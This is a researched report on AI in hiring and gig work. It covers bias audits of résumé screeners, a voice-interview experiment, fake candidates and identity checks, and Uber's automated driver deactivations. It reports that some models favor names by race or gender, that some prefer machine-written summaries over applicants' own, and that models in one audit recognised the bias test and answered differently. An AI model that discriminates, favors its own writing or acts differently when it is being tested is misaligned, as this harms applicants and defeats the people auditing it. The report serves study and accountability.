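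The researchers began with about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States and created four pairs of candidates for each one. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer that person a phone screen. The researchers set each model to give its most likely answer every time, which removes most of the random variation.

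If a model gives the two candidates in a pair different answers, the name is almost certainly the reason. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model from OpenAI, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the other 1,396, it passed only the White-named candidate in 953 and only the Black-named candidate in 443. If names had no effect, these two counts should be nearly equal. The difference of 510 is 2.12% of all pairs, so White-named candidates passed 2.12 percentage points more often.

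Whether a gap of that size would violate the four-fifths rule depends on the share of candidates who pass. If half the White-named candidates pass, Black-named candidates pass at about 96% of that rate, well above the rule's 80% threshold. If only a tenth pass, the figure is about 79%, just below the threshold.

The method has two limitations. A name also suggests class, education and nationality, so the audit doesn't measure the effect of race alone. And a gap between the scores for two names doesn't show whether the model lowered one score or raised the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) addressed the second problem by adding a third résumé with no name, which revealed two effects that comparing only the named résumés would have missed. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a Black, Hispanic or White name than when it had none, while a Claude model scored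 a well-qualified résumé higher with either a man's or a woman's name than with none.

### Newer models and opposite results

The best-known audit of AI screening is Wilson and Caliskan (2024), *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. It tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can rank résumés by how closely they match a job description. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the test used 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and 120 first names, in more than three million combinations. The researchers' employer, the University of Washington, reports that the models favored White-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%, and never favored Black men's names over White men's. These percentages measure how often the models showed a preference, not how strong it was. Wilson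 and Caliskan also found that résumé length and how often a name appears in written text affected selection, so some of the preference may be a response to unfamiliar names.

Later audits have mostly found different results. Of the 14 models that Gao and colleagues tested, only GPT-3.5 favored White names. Nine of the 13 newer models favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 was also the only model to favor men, by 1.92 points, while most of the newer models favored women, in one case by 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when they later trained models against bias, but the study didn't test this, and GPT-3.5 was the only older model it included.

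Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points, against an overall rate of 56%. Black names received slightly higher ratings, by 0.047 points on a five-point scale, but that difference was not significant after the correction either.

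A test may find no bias because it isn't sensitive enough to detect it, so Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by planting artificial disparities in the triage rankings. The analysis recovered a planted gap of 0.5 positions almost exactly, but it could not reliably detect one of 0.1. They later enlarged the hiring test enough to rule out a ranking penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 positions. The experiments used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so they covered a narrow range of applicants.

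The researchers also found a problem that could affect other audits. When they asked models to rank four identical applications with different names, the models ranked them as tied every time. Asked afterward about the purpose of the request, the models usually identified it as a test of bias. The researchers therefore disguised the test by mixing in candidates of varying quality, and they balanced the names across many rankings. In these rankings, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 positions, an effect at least as large as any they found for race or gender. An employer can remove that advantage by shuffling the list.

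The results also depend on what the model is asked. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, in versions that presented the same person as a man or a woman from one of six ethnic groups. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. A model could therefore invite more women to interview and still suggest paying them less. Vohra and Ravikiran cite a 2024 study in which models favored some groups when choosing whom to hire but penalized them when setting salaries.

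Keita and colleagues changed the wording of the résumés as well as the name, using stereotypical phrases such as "people manager" in the female versions and "technical lead" in the male ones. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they varied the phrases separately from the name, title and pronouns. The male phrases raised the estimate for all four models, whether acting as an ordinary recruiter or as the expert. A male name, title and pronouns raised it for three of the four as an ordinary recruiter and for one as the expert. Much of the original gap therefore came from wording, which an applicant can edit if she knows it lowers the estimate.

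Most of these audits used short, artificial prompts, and live systems may behave differently. Keita and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks that added realistic context to the prompt. This produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points in favor of Black and female candidates, despite instructions to avoid bias. An employer can't assume that an audit that found no bias in one model also applies to the next version, or to the same version with a different prompt.

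### When the screener prefers its own writing

An applicant's chances can also depend on who or what wrote her résumé. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models favor their own writing, using 2,245 résumés that people wrote before such tools were common. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. The same model then compared the new summary with the original, without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger. Both summaries described the same applicant, with the same qualifications.

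After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the writing, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. These figures are the difference between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the applicant's. GPT-4o, at 82%, picked its own about 91 times out of 100 and the applicant's about nine times. Better writing doesn't fully explain this, because the three models that the researchers checked against human judges tended to choose their own summaries even when the judges preferred the applicant's. That check was small, with 18 judges who each read 30 pairs.

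To estimate how this would affect a shortlist, the researchers took five candidates at a time and entered each one twice, with the original summary and with the model's. The model then chose four of the ten entries. Across 24 occupations, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The disadvantage for people who wrote their own summaries was greatest in fields such as sales and accounting. But the simulation assumes that half the applicants use the employer's model, and the effect on a real shortlist would depend on what the other applicants use.

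"Self-preference" may also be the wrong name for some of this bias. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reexamined earlier experiments on tasks such as mathematics, coding and summarizing news. When a model had given a poor answer, they replaced it with an equally poor answer from another model, and the judging model usually chose the replacement too. They attribute about 90% of the measured self-preference to uncertainty on hard questions, where the model chooses badly regardless of who wrote the answer. They didn't test résumés, but Xu and colleagues' comparisons between models also suggest that some of the bias isn't self-preference. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to people's, but it preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. A general preference for machine-written prose would explain that better than self-recognition, and it would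 hurt an applicant who writes her own summary just as much.

The effect shrinks when the model sees more of the application. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of those models then scored the results from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favored model's letters gained an average of 0.45 points. When they also saw the candidate's CV, the largest average gain fell to 0.12 points. The strongest self-preference in that condition was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed none. Xu and colleagues showed their models only the summaries, so their figures probably overstate the effect on a full application.

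Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker candidates letters from another. In the worst combination, about two of the stronger 25 lost their places because of the model that wrote their letters. Random variation in scoring also displaced about two, even when everyone used the same model. The stronger candidates' letters in the worst combination came from a small model that runs on a laptop. The researchers treat such models as the option for people who can't pay, but many applicants without a subscription use the free version of a commercial chatbot, so the link to income is uncertain. The study included no letters written by people, so it doesn't show how those would have fared.

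Employers can reduce the bias fairly easily. When Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, GPT-4o's bias fell from 82% to 61% and that of Meta's Llama 3.3 fell from 79% to 30%. Letting two very small models vote alongside each large one cut the bias to between 23% and 30%. But very small models may also be worse at recognizing a good summary, which the bias score doesn't measure.

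### The voice-interview experiment

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) studied real applicants and followed them into their jobs. They worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, and they randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to three groups. An AI voice agent interviewed the first group, human recruiters interviewed the second, and applicants in the third could choose either.

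The agent said at the start that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. In every group, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and test results and decided whether to make an offer.

Most of the firm's recruiters expected the AI interviews to be worse, and only 15% thought they would lead to more offers. The table compares the 40,103 applications assigned to the AI with the 13,557 assigned to a recruiter.

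| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still employed after one month | 46 | 54 |

Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to be employed a month later. Each difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Applicants were assigned to the groups at random, so the AI group didn't just have better applicants.

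In both groups, about 82% of the people who started work were still there a month later. This suggests that the recruiters didn't make more offers just because they had become lenient, since the additional hires should then have been less suitable and left sooner. *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Chicago Booth, Jabarian's business school, reports that people who started after an AI interview were 6% more likely to stay, but in the paper that figure covers everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started. The abstract of a later version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), *Voice AI in Firms*, adds that the productivity of the people hired didn't decline.

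The transcripts suggest why the AI interviews went better. The typical AI interview covered nine topics, compared with five for a recruiter's, and recruiters ended interviews early far more often. Some applicants may therefore never have had the chance to tell a recruiter about useful experience. In the 2026 abstract, Jabarian and Henkel emphasize consistency. When recruiters each interview in their own way, some of the apparent difference between two applicants comes from how they were interviewed.

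Some of the improvement may come from separating the interviewer from the judge, which a firm could also do with two people, rather than from the AI itself. Recruiters assessed the interviews they had conducted themselves, but had taken no part in the AI interviews they assessed. They also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. They gave those fewer low scores, but relied less on the interview score and more on the language test when making offers.

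Of the applicants who chose an interviewer, 78% picked the AI, perhaps because it could call at any time, including right after the invitation. The procedure may also have raised that share, because the AI called people who didn't respond and explained how it worked before asking them to choose. Those who picked the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who picked a recruiter. In a survey that 14% of invited applicants completed, the AI and human groups were about equally willing to recommend the firm. Respondents found the AI less natural, but 3.3% of those it interviewed reported gender discrimination, compared with 6% of those interviewed by a human. The 6% figure reflects only about 20 people.

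About 7% of the AI's interviews broke down for technical reasons, and another 5% ended because the applicant didn't want to talk to an AI. The comparison includes these applicants, so the average gain already accounts for those failures. Successful remote applicants typically waited about a week for an offer after an AI interview, compared with two and a half days after a human one, because recruiters were slower to review the AI's conversations.

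Jabarian and Henkel published their plan for the experiment in *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* on the day it began, which limited their ability to choose favorable outcomes afterward. The firm supplied the data but had no part in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became the firm's chief AI economist, an unpaid advisory post. He cautions in the Chicago Booth article that voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best. The experiment covered one firm, one country and one kind of work, in an industry where up to 60% of staff may leave each year, so one month is a short time in which to judge whether a hire is a good match.

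### How both sets of results can be true

A résumé screener judges people on a fixed document, and if it misreads a career gap, the applicant can't explain. The interviewer in this experiment collected more information and passed it to a person who decided, so the results don't support rejecting résumés automatically. Leaving the decision to a person isn't a complete safeguard, though, since participants in another University of Washington study copied the biases of a simulated AI adviser.

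The studies also use different standards. A name audit compares the model with equal treatment, whereas Jabarian and Henkel compared the AI with the firm's recruiters. A model can therefore treat names unequally and still compare well with human recruiters. Gao and colleagues note that a large field experiment with human employers found a gap of about 1.6 percentage points in favor of White names. That gap was smaller than GPT-3.5's but larger than those of several newer models, whichever group those models favored. Replacing a biased recruiter with a less biased model can help the people the recruiter disfavored, even though the model still makes unfair errors.

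Some applicants can also do worse even when the average improves. In an invented example, speech recognition works poorly on the accents of a tenth of applicants, and their chance of an offer falls from 8.7% with a recruiter to 5% with the AI. If everyone else's chance rises to about 10.3%, the overall rate is still the 9.7% that Jabarian and Henkel found. A firm therefore needs results for each group before it can say that the AI helps applicants in general.

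### What happened to the people who were rejected

None of these experiments measured how well the rejected applicants would have done the job. Name audits can't measure this, because their candidates don't exist or never applied. They can show that a model treats two equal résumés differently, but a model that ignored names and chose at random would also pass. Pagan and colleagues' "stronger" candidates were those whose CVs the evaluating model had scored highest, which is weak evidence of how well they would work.

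Employers rarely find out either, because they see outcomes only for the people they accept. Pagan and colleagues point out that an interviewer will probably notice a weak candidate who got through on a polished letter, but nobody will meet the strong candidate who was turned down in that person's favor.

The interview experiment gives some evidence of how many suitable people a firm misses. The groups were alike at the start, so both should have contained about the same number of suitable people, yet eight fewer per 1,000 were in work after a month in the human-interviewer group than in the AI group. Unless the interview itself affected how long people stayed, the process with human interviewers rejected or lost at least eight people per 1,000 who would have lasted. But about 900 of every 1,000 applicants in each group got no offer, and the comparison can't show how many more of them would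 have done well.

The firm's records could show some of this. Its recruiters differed considerably in how often they made offers, and its scheduling software assigned applicants to them almost at random. If the additional people hired by lenient recruiters at a given site stayed as long as the other hires there, the site's stricter recruiters were probably turning away suitable applicants. This comparison would work only for borderline applicants, because the firm would still have no outcomes for people whom every recruiter rejects.

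To learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job, a firm would have to hire a random sample of them. In the AI group, 36,199 applications led to no offer, though some of those applicants had dropped out or were ineligible. Trial offers to one in a hundred would have added about 360 to the 3,904 offers the firm made. The firm would have had to train some people who soon left, but it would also have had its first direct estimate of how many good workers it was missing.

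## AI-written applications, fake candidates and identity checks

Applicants now write with the same kind of language model that employers use to read their applications. A tailored letter that once took effort now takes seconds, so it proves less about the person who sent it. Sometimes an employer can't be sure this person exists. Many employers now ask for proof that is harder to produce, and honest applicants have to supply it too.

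### Why a tailored letter used to mean something

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signalling in 1973. An employer can't see how able an applicant is, but it can see whether she has done something that takes effort or money, which is informative if it takes able people less. Suppose a letter tailored to a programming job is worth $10 to the sender in improved prospects. A good programmer grasps the task quickly and can write the letter with $4 worth of effort, while a weak one would need $15 worth. Only the good programmer writes one, so the employer can infer ability from the letter even if nothing in it demonstrates skill. If software reduces the effort to a few cents' worth for both, both send a letter and the employer can no longer tell them apart by it.

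An economist writing for Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's publication, points out that cover letters also showed an applicant's interest in the job. Someone who can write only five good letters in an evening will send them to the five employers she likes best.

### What happened on Freelancer.com

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) tested the theory on Freelancer.com, where employers post small tasks and freelancers bid for them with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT was released partway through this period, in November 2022, and the site introduced its own tool for writing proposals in April 2023.

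A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they engaged with the job posting. A proposal that nearly copied the same worker's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. Galdin and Silbert estimated effort from the time between opening the posting and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT was released.

In that earlier period, the evidence fitted the theory well. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and among the people hired, those who had made more effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers acted as if they knew this, favouring more tailored proposals. Raising a proposal's tailoring score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between proposals, helped a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by about $26.

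By 2024 the same improvement was worth only about $15, and a high score no longer predicted good work. Proposals written with the site's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT, and those that took longer tended to score lower. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of the platform, found that the link between tailored letters and callbacks weakened by 51% after an AI writing tool arrived.

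To estimate who loses from this, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated it with proposals that carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when hiring depended more on price. Average wages fell by 5%, which left employers about as well off as before despite the weaker hires.

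These percentages probably overstate what has happened so far, because real proposals still had some value in 2024. The model also estimates ability from workers' prices and effort, without testing their skills separately, and leaves out any improvement AI made to their work. Employers filling permanent posts can also use interviews and references, which few people would arrange for a $100 task.

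The hiring data suggest that employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which depend mostly on past work on the site, in place of letters. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score was worth about $28 before ChatGPT and $46 in 2024. A good record takes many completed jobs to build, so it is harder to produce than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. In the later period, 84% of the workers who applied had never won a job on the site.

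AI doesn't necessarily help the applicants who use it. In the field experiments reported in *Labor market signals* (2026), AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. It mainly improved standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. Recruiters who learned about the use of AI valued good letters written by people more highly.

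Cawley (2026), in *Neither side thinks hiring is working*, reports that some young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. But the models Xu and colleagues tested usually preferred summaries written by a model. Applicants who don't know whether a person or a model will read their CV can't tell which style will hurt their chances.

### One job advert at The Markup

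Andrew Losowsky, an editor at the American technology news site The Markup, described hiring an engineer in *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026). More than 400 applications arrived within 12 hours, and he read them himself because The Markup doesn't screen with AI. Many looked genuine until he compared them. Applicants with different names shared phone numbers or email addresses. Their reasons for wanting the job followed the same four-sentence pattern, and some had work histories that fit the job advert better than they fit the employer named. One applicant claimed to have built The Markup's own website.

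The Markup took the advert off three large job boards in less than a day and looked for candidates through its own outreach. After that, few suspicious applications arrived. The decision was sensible for a small newsroom, but honest engineers who search those boards and know nobody in journalism never saw the job.

One suspicious application had a strong résumé, and Losowsky knew someone at a company listed on it. This contact confirmed the applicant's employment and recommended him highly. But in the video interview, the candidate gave vague answers and said it was freezing in his North Carolina town on a day when it was 82°F. Losowsky sent a screenshot to his contact, who replied that this was not the man the company had hired.

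The evidence against the candidate varied in strength. Plenty of nervous people give vague answers, particularly in a second language. The weather was harder to explain, and the screenshot was conclusive, but Losowsky could use it only because of a lucky connection. He describes the other suspects as "probably fake" and doesn't say how many there were. *Hiring in an era of fake candidates, real scams and AI slop* reports almost all the same signs in every recent technical hire, which suggests the experience is common among such employers but doesn't provide a rate.

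### Court cases, surveys and a forecast

The best-documented fake candidates are North Korean IT workers who take remote jobs under other people's names to earn money for their government. North Korea has sent thousands of them abroad, according to an official announcement quoted by AARP. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a network that used at least 80 stolen identities, placed workers at more than 100 American companies and earned over $5 million. The department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme* reports a five-year sentence for a man who sold stolen identities to workers who got jobs at 40 companies. In a laptop farm, an accomplice keeps the computers that employers send to these workers. Fortune (2025) covered the sentencing of Christina Chapman, whose scheme the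 authorities described as one of the largest of its kind that the department had charged. In May 2026 the department announced the sentencing of two American accomplices, the seventh and eighth in five months.

These cases establish that impostors get hired and that their victims include the people whose names they use. They can't show how common impostors are, because prosecutors count only the schemes they discover. They also don't show that AI caused the problem, since an impostor can use a stolen identity and a willing accomplice without it.

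Surveys help fill the gap, but their evidence is weaker. In a 2025 survey of 3,000 job candidates by the consultancy Gartner, 6% admitted to interview fraud, meaning they had posed as someone else or had someone pose as them. Gartner's *Just 26% of Job Applicants Trust AI Will Fairly Evaluate Them* (2025) also predicts that one in four candidate profiles worldwide will be fake by 2028. This forecast counts profiles, which are much easier to multiply than people. If 900 honest applicants submit one profile each and a single group submits 300 fake ones, a quarter of the profiles are fake.

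Other figures mix fraud with behaviour that may be harmless. In a 2025 survey by Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, 36% of American job seekers said they had used AI to alter their appearance, voice or background in video interviews, which could include hiding a messy bedroom. Of those who had done so, 37% wanted to hide their physical appearance or identity traits, which is understandable if they expect discrimination. A check that treats altered video as a sign of an impostor would flag these applicants too.

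### What honest applicants now have to provide

Another Greenhouse survey, published in November 2026, covered 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, including Britain and Ireland. *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026), in the trade publication Human Resources Director, reports that 57% had added another human interview because of the surge in AI-driven applications. *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 90% of employers in the British and Irish part of the survey had changed their hiring process in response to fake or AI-generated applications. Shortlisted candidates there waited an average of 19 days for a first interview.

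The most quoted result is that 90% of all respondents believe they have turned away real candidates whose applications looked fake or AI-generated. Respondents who believe they did this only once are included, so the figure doesn't measure how often it happens. It is more worrying that 34% said they often screen out legitimate candidates for this reason. Both figures rest on guesses, because employers seldom find out who the people they rejected were. Greenhouse also has a commercial interest in these results, since it sells AI interviews and recommends them for every applicant as the solution.

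In Greenhouse's 2025 survey, 39% of American hiring managers said they were holding more in-person interviews to check that candidates were authentic. HR Dive noted that the survey report also recommended identity verification. The Irish Times' *Human resources doesn’t need to be the CIA* (2026) calls the new identity checks a depressing consequence of the AI arms race in recruitment.

A typical identity check compares an official photo document with a live image of the applicant's face. A match is evidence that the applicant is the person pictured in the document. It doesn't show whether the applicant wrote the application letter or can do the job. The check also won't stop one person from interviewing and another from turning up for work, unless the employer repeats the comparison on the first day. An in-person meeting can test skill as well as identity, but it requires someone to travel.

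Spence's theory suggests a problem with these replacements, because a demanding requirement reveals ability only if able people find it easier to meet. A trip to the office is easiest for people who live nearby, can take a day off and have nobody to look after at home. It is hardest for remote workers, many of whom chose remote work because they lack one of those advantages. If five finalists each spend $400 on travel and one gets the job, the other four lose $1,600 between them, unless the employer pays.

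Disabled applicants may face other obstacles. A video check that requires facing the camera and following on-screen instructions can be difficult for a blind applicant. A deaf applicant who pauses for an interpreter may seem to be waiting for a prompt. American law entitles disabled applicants to reasonable accommodations, but asking for one can mean disclosing a disability before the employer makes a hiring decision.

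Applicants whose documents are missing or don't match can fail an identity check before anyone has considered their skills. A refugee may have no passport, and someone who has recently married or changed gender may have an identity document in one name and a degree in another. The Greenhouse and Gartner figures don't show how many honest people fail checks for reasons like these. An early document check also reveals an applicant's age and often her place of birth, which she may have left off her résumé on purpose.

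Applicants also have good reason to distrust requests for identity documents. Scammers copied The Markup's job advert, sent job seekers tests with its logo and a fake contract, then asked for financial details. Nearly 50,000 people reported employment scams to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation, over three years (Munis, 2026, *Job scams are getting more sophisticated, and they’re costing Americans millions*). Someone who refuses to send her passport to an unfamiliar recruiter is being careful, but the recruiter may think she has something to hide.

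### The employer's loss and the timing of the check

In the two cases from May 2026, employers paid $1.2 million in wages and spent more than $1.5 million repairing the damage, according to Daily Security Review's *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms*. Gartner warns that a fraudulent candidate can pose far more serious cybersecurity risks than an ordinary bad hire. The Justice Department reported that the FBI has asked companies to vet remote workers more carefully.

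The threshold formula shows how this can lead to many wrongful rejections. Suppose a fraudulent hire would cost an employer $50,000, while losing a good applicant costs it only $500 because others nearly as good are waiting. The employer then saves money by rejecting anyone with more than about a 1% chance of being an impostor. If a genuine applicant who is rejected loses $10,000 in pay while she looks for another job, counting her loss raises the threshold to about 17%.

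Checking an applicant's identity is usually better than rejecting them on suspicion. But if The Markup had demanded documents from everyone at the start, it would have collected more than 400 people's private data to fill one job. Checking only the finalists would protect it about as well against hiring an impostor. It would do less to reduce the number of applications, so some employers will still want to check early.

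Employers can also let applicants choose how to prove who they are: by a document, a visit or a reference from someone who has worked with them. American employers already have to inspect documents showing a new hire's identity and right to work, and the worker chooses which of the accepted documents to show. A similar choice during hiring would help many people whom a single video check excludes. The screenshot that exposed the stand-in at The Markup could also have cleared an honest engineer who was bad at small talk.

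## Uber drivers dismissed by automated fraud detection

Automated screening can continue after someone gets work. Uber, which connects passengers with drivers and runs the delivery service Uber Eats, keeps checking people while they use its app. Someone who fails a check can lose access to the app, which platforms call deactivation, and their income stops the same day. This may not legally be a dismissal, because many drivers are self-employed. A Dutch appeal court refused in January to classify Uber drivers as employees as a group, according to *Uber ruling* (2026) by Eurofound, the EU's agency for working conditions.

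### How a trip becomes a flag

A ride-hailing app uses a driver's location to match her with passengers, so the company has a record of every route she takes, which can also reveal fraud. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber suspended some drivers when its systems classified them as having taken needless detours to inflate fares or accepted trips they never meant to complete. Drivers can also take detours or leave trips uncompleted for innocent reasons, such as a closed road or a passenger who never appeared.

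Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to such data, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the Dutch litigation by the law firm BDK Advokati. Even if each rule is accurate, many rules together can wrongly flag a lot of honest people. For example, if 50 rules each wrongly flag one in 1,000 honest drivers a month, and their errors are independent, together they flag almost 5% of honest drivers each month.

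Drivers can also be deactivated for poor passenger ratings rather than suspected fraud. Ratings also affect drivers who keep their accounts. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing might lower their ratings. It also cites a Bologna court's 2020 ruling against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system had cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

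Uber's app asks workers for selfies, and software compares each one with earlier photos to check that the account holder is the person working.

### Four drivers and two reviewers

Four former drivers from London, Birmingham and Lisbon took Uber to court in Amsterdam with the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Uber had flagged each of them for "fraudulent activity". They denied it, and nobody had reported the alleged fraud to the police, according to ITPro's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over 'robo-firing' algorithm*. In its messages, Uber gave three of them no details of the alleged fraud and told all four that the decision was final.

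The drivers relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts solely automated decisions. Uber replied that its decisions weren't automated. It said that ERAF only raised a signal, that a specialised team then investigated the facts, and that two members of the team had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted that this was "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the claim, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

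A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a different group of drivers within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). Uber had not defended that case, so the order is weak evidence about the quality of Uber's reviews.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the first ruling for three of the four drivers. Uber had not explained how its two reviewers influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The reviewers worked in Kraków, and Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. On this evidence the court did not consider the review "much more than a purely symbolic act".

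The remaining driver lost. Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court thought the interview made real human involvement plausible enough. A company could easily hold an interview to satisfy the court, but the interview would still give the driver a chance to explain, for example, that a road was closed, which two people reading a fraud signal in another country might never learn.

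The court effectively put the burden on Uber to prove what its staff did. It ruled for three of the four drivers and against one without deciding whether any of them had committed fraud.

### What Uber had to disclose

Uber also had to tell the three drivers how the automated part of the decision worked. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš analyses this ruling and two others from the same day. Metikoš explains that the court required companies to name the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. For example, a driver might learn that detours counted for more than cancelled trips, but not how long a detour had to be to count.

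Uber argued that disclosure would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters evade detection. The court said this could not justify withholding everything, because Uber could protect its secrets well enough by disclosing only part of the information.

In one of the other rulings, which also involved drivers accused of fraud, the court gave Uber one month to hand over personal data. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, notes that a PDF did not count as machine-readable. A driver who has to compare thousands of trips with a vague accusation needs records she can sort and search.

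The court held that the right to an explanation applies only to fully automated decisions, so a company that properly involves its staff in a decision owes the driver less information about its software. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and points out that Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020.

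On 5 October 2023, the district court ruled that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two of the drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic. ADCU is not neutral, having backed the drivers, but Eurofound's record of the case gives the same result and sums. The penalty was €4,000 a day, so the €584,000 covers 146 days of non-compliance. The judge refused to cap the penalty and suggested that Uber might be withholding information to avoid giving "an insight into its business and revenue model".

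### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority judged Uber's practices across Europe more harshly. In a decision dated 17 August 2026, it fined the company €824,990,000 for automated deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The case began with a complaint that the French regulator, CNIL, received in 2020 from a French human rights organisation on behalf of 171 drivers. According to CNIL's statement *Automated decisions* (2026), nobody at Uber took part when its systems blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, or temporarily or permanently for low ratings.

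Uber says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently deactivated a driver without human review. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because in 2021 it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. That number leaves out other years and all suspensions for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published its own total, according to *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026), so outsiders can't tell how many people lost work.

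The size of the fine depends more on Uber's turnover than on the number of drivers. EU law allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and Rijo calculates that Uber's is about 1.85%. The authority says Uber has since stopped the violations. Uber has appealed, and the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, confirms that no court has given a final ruling.

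The fine doesn't compensate drivers for lost earnings. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. Another group is using Article 22 to challenge software that affects every working driver. The group objects to Uber automatically setting drivers' pay and allocating trips, according to Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a document in the Dutch court register.

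### A courier and his selfies

Pa Edrissa Manjang, who is Black, started delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. He said the app asked him for selfies so often that it amounted to racial harassment. In April 2021 Uber Eats told him it would give him no more work because of "continued mismatches" between his photos. Manjang said his appearance had not changed.

A long run of mismatches can mean either that someone else is using a courier's account or that the software is bad at recognising its owner. If the software wrongly rejects genuine couriers 1% of the time and each error is independent, only one genuine courier in a million will be rejected three times in a row. But the errors may not be independent, because the same software checks the same face every time. If it fails to recognise one particular courier half the time, he has a one-in-eight chance of three straight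 rejections. A person comparing the photos could often tell whether someone else was using the account.

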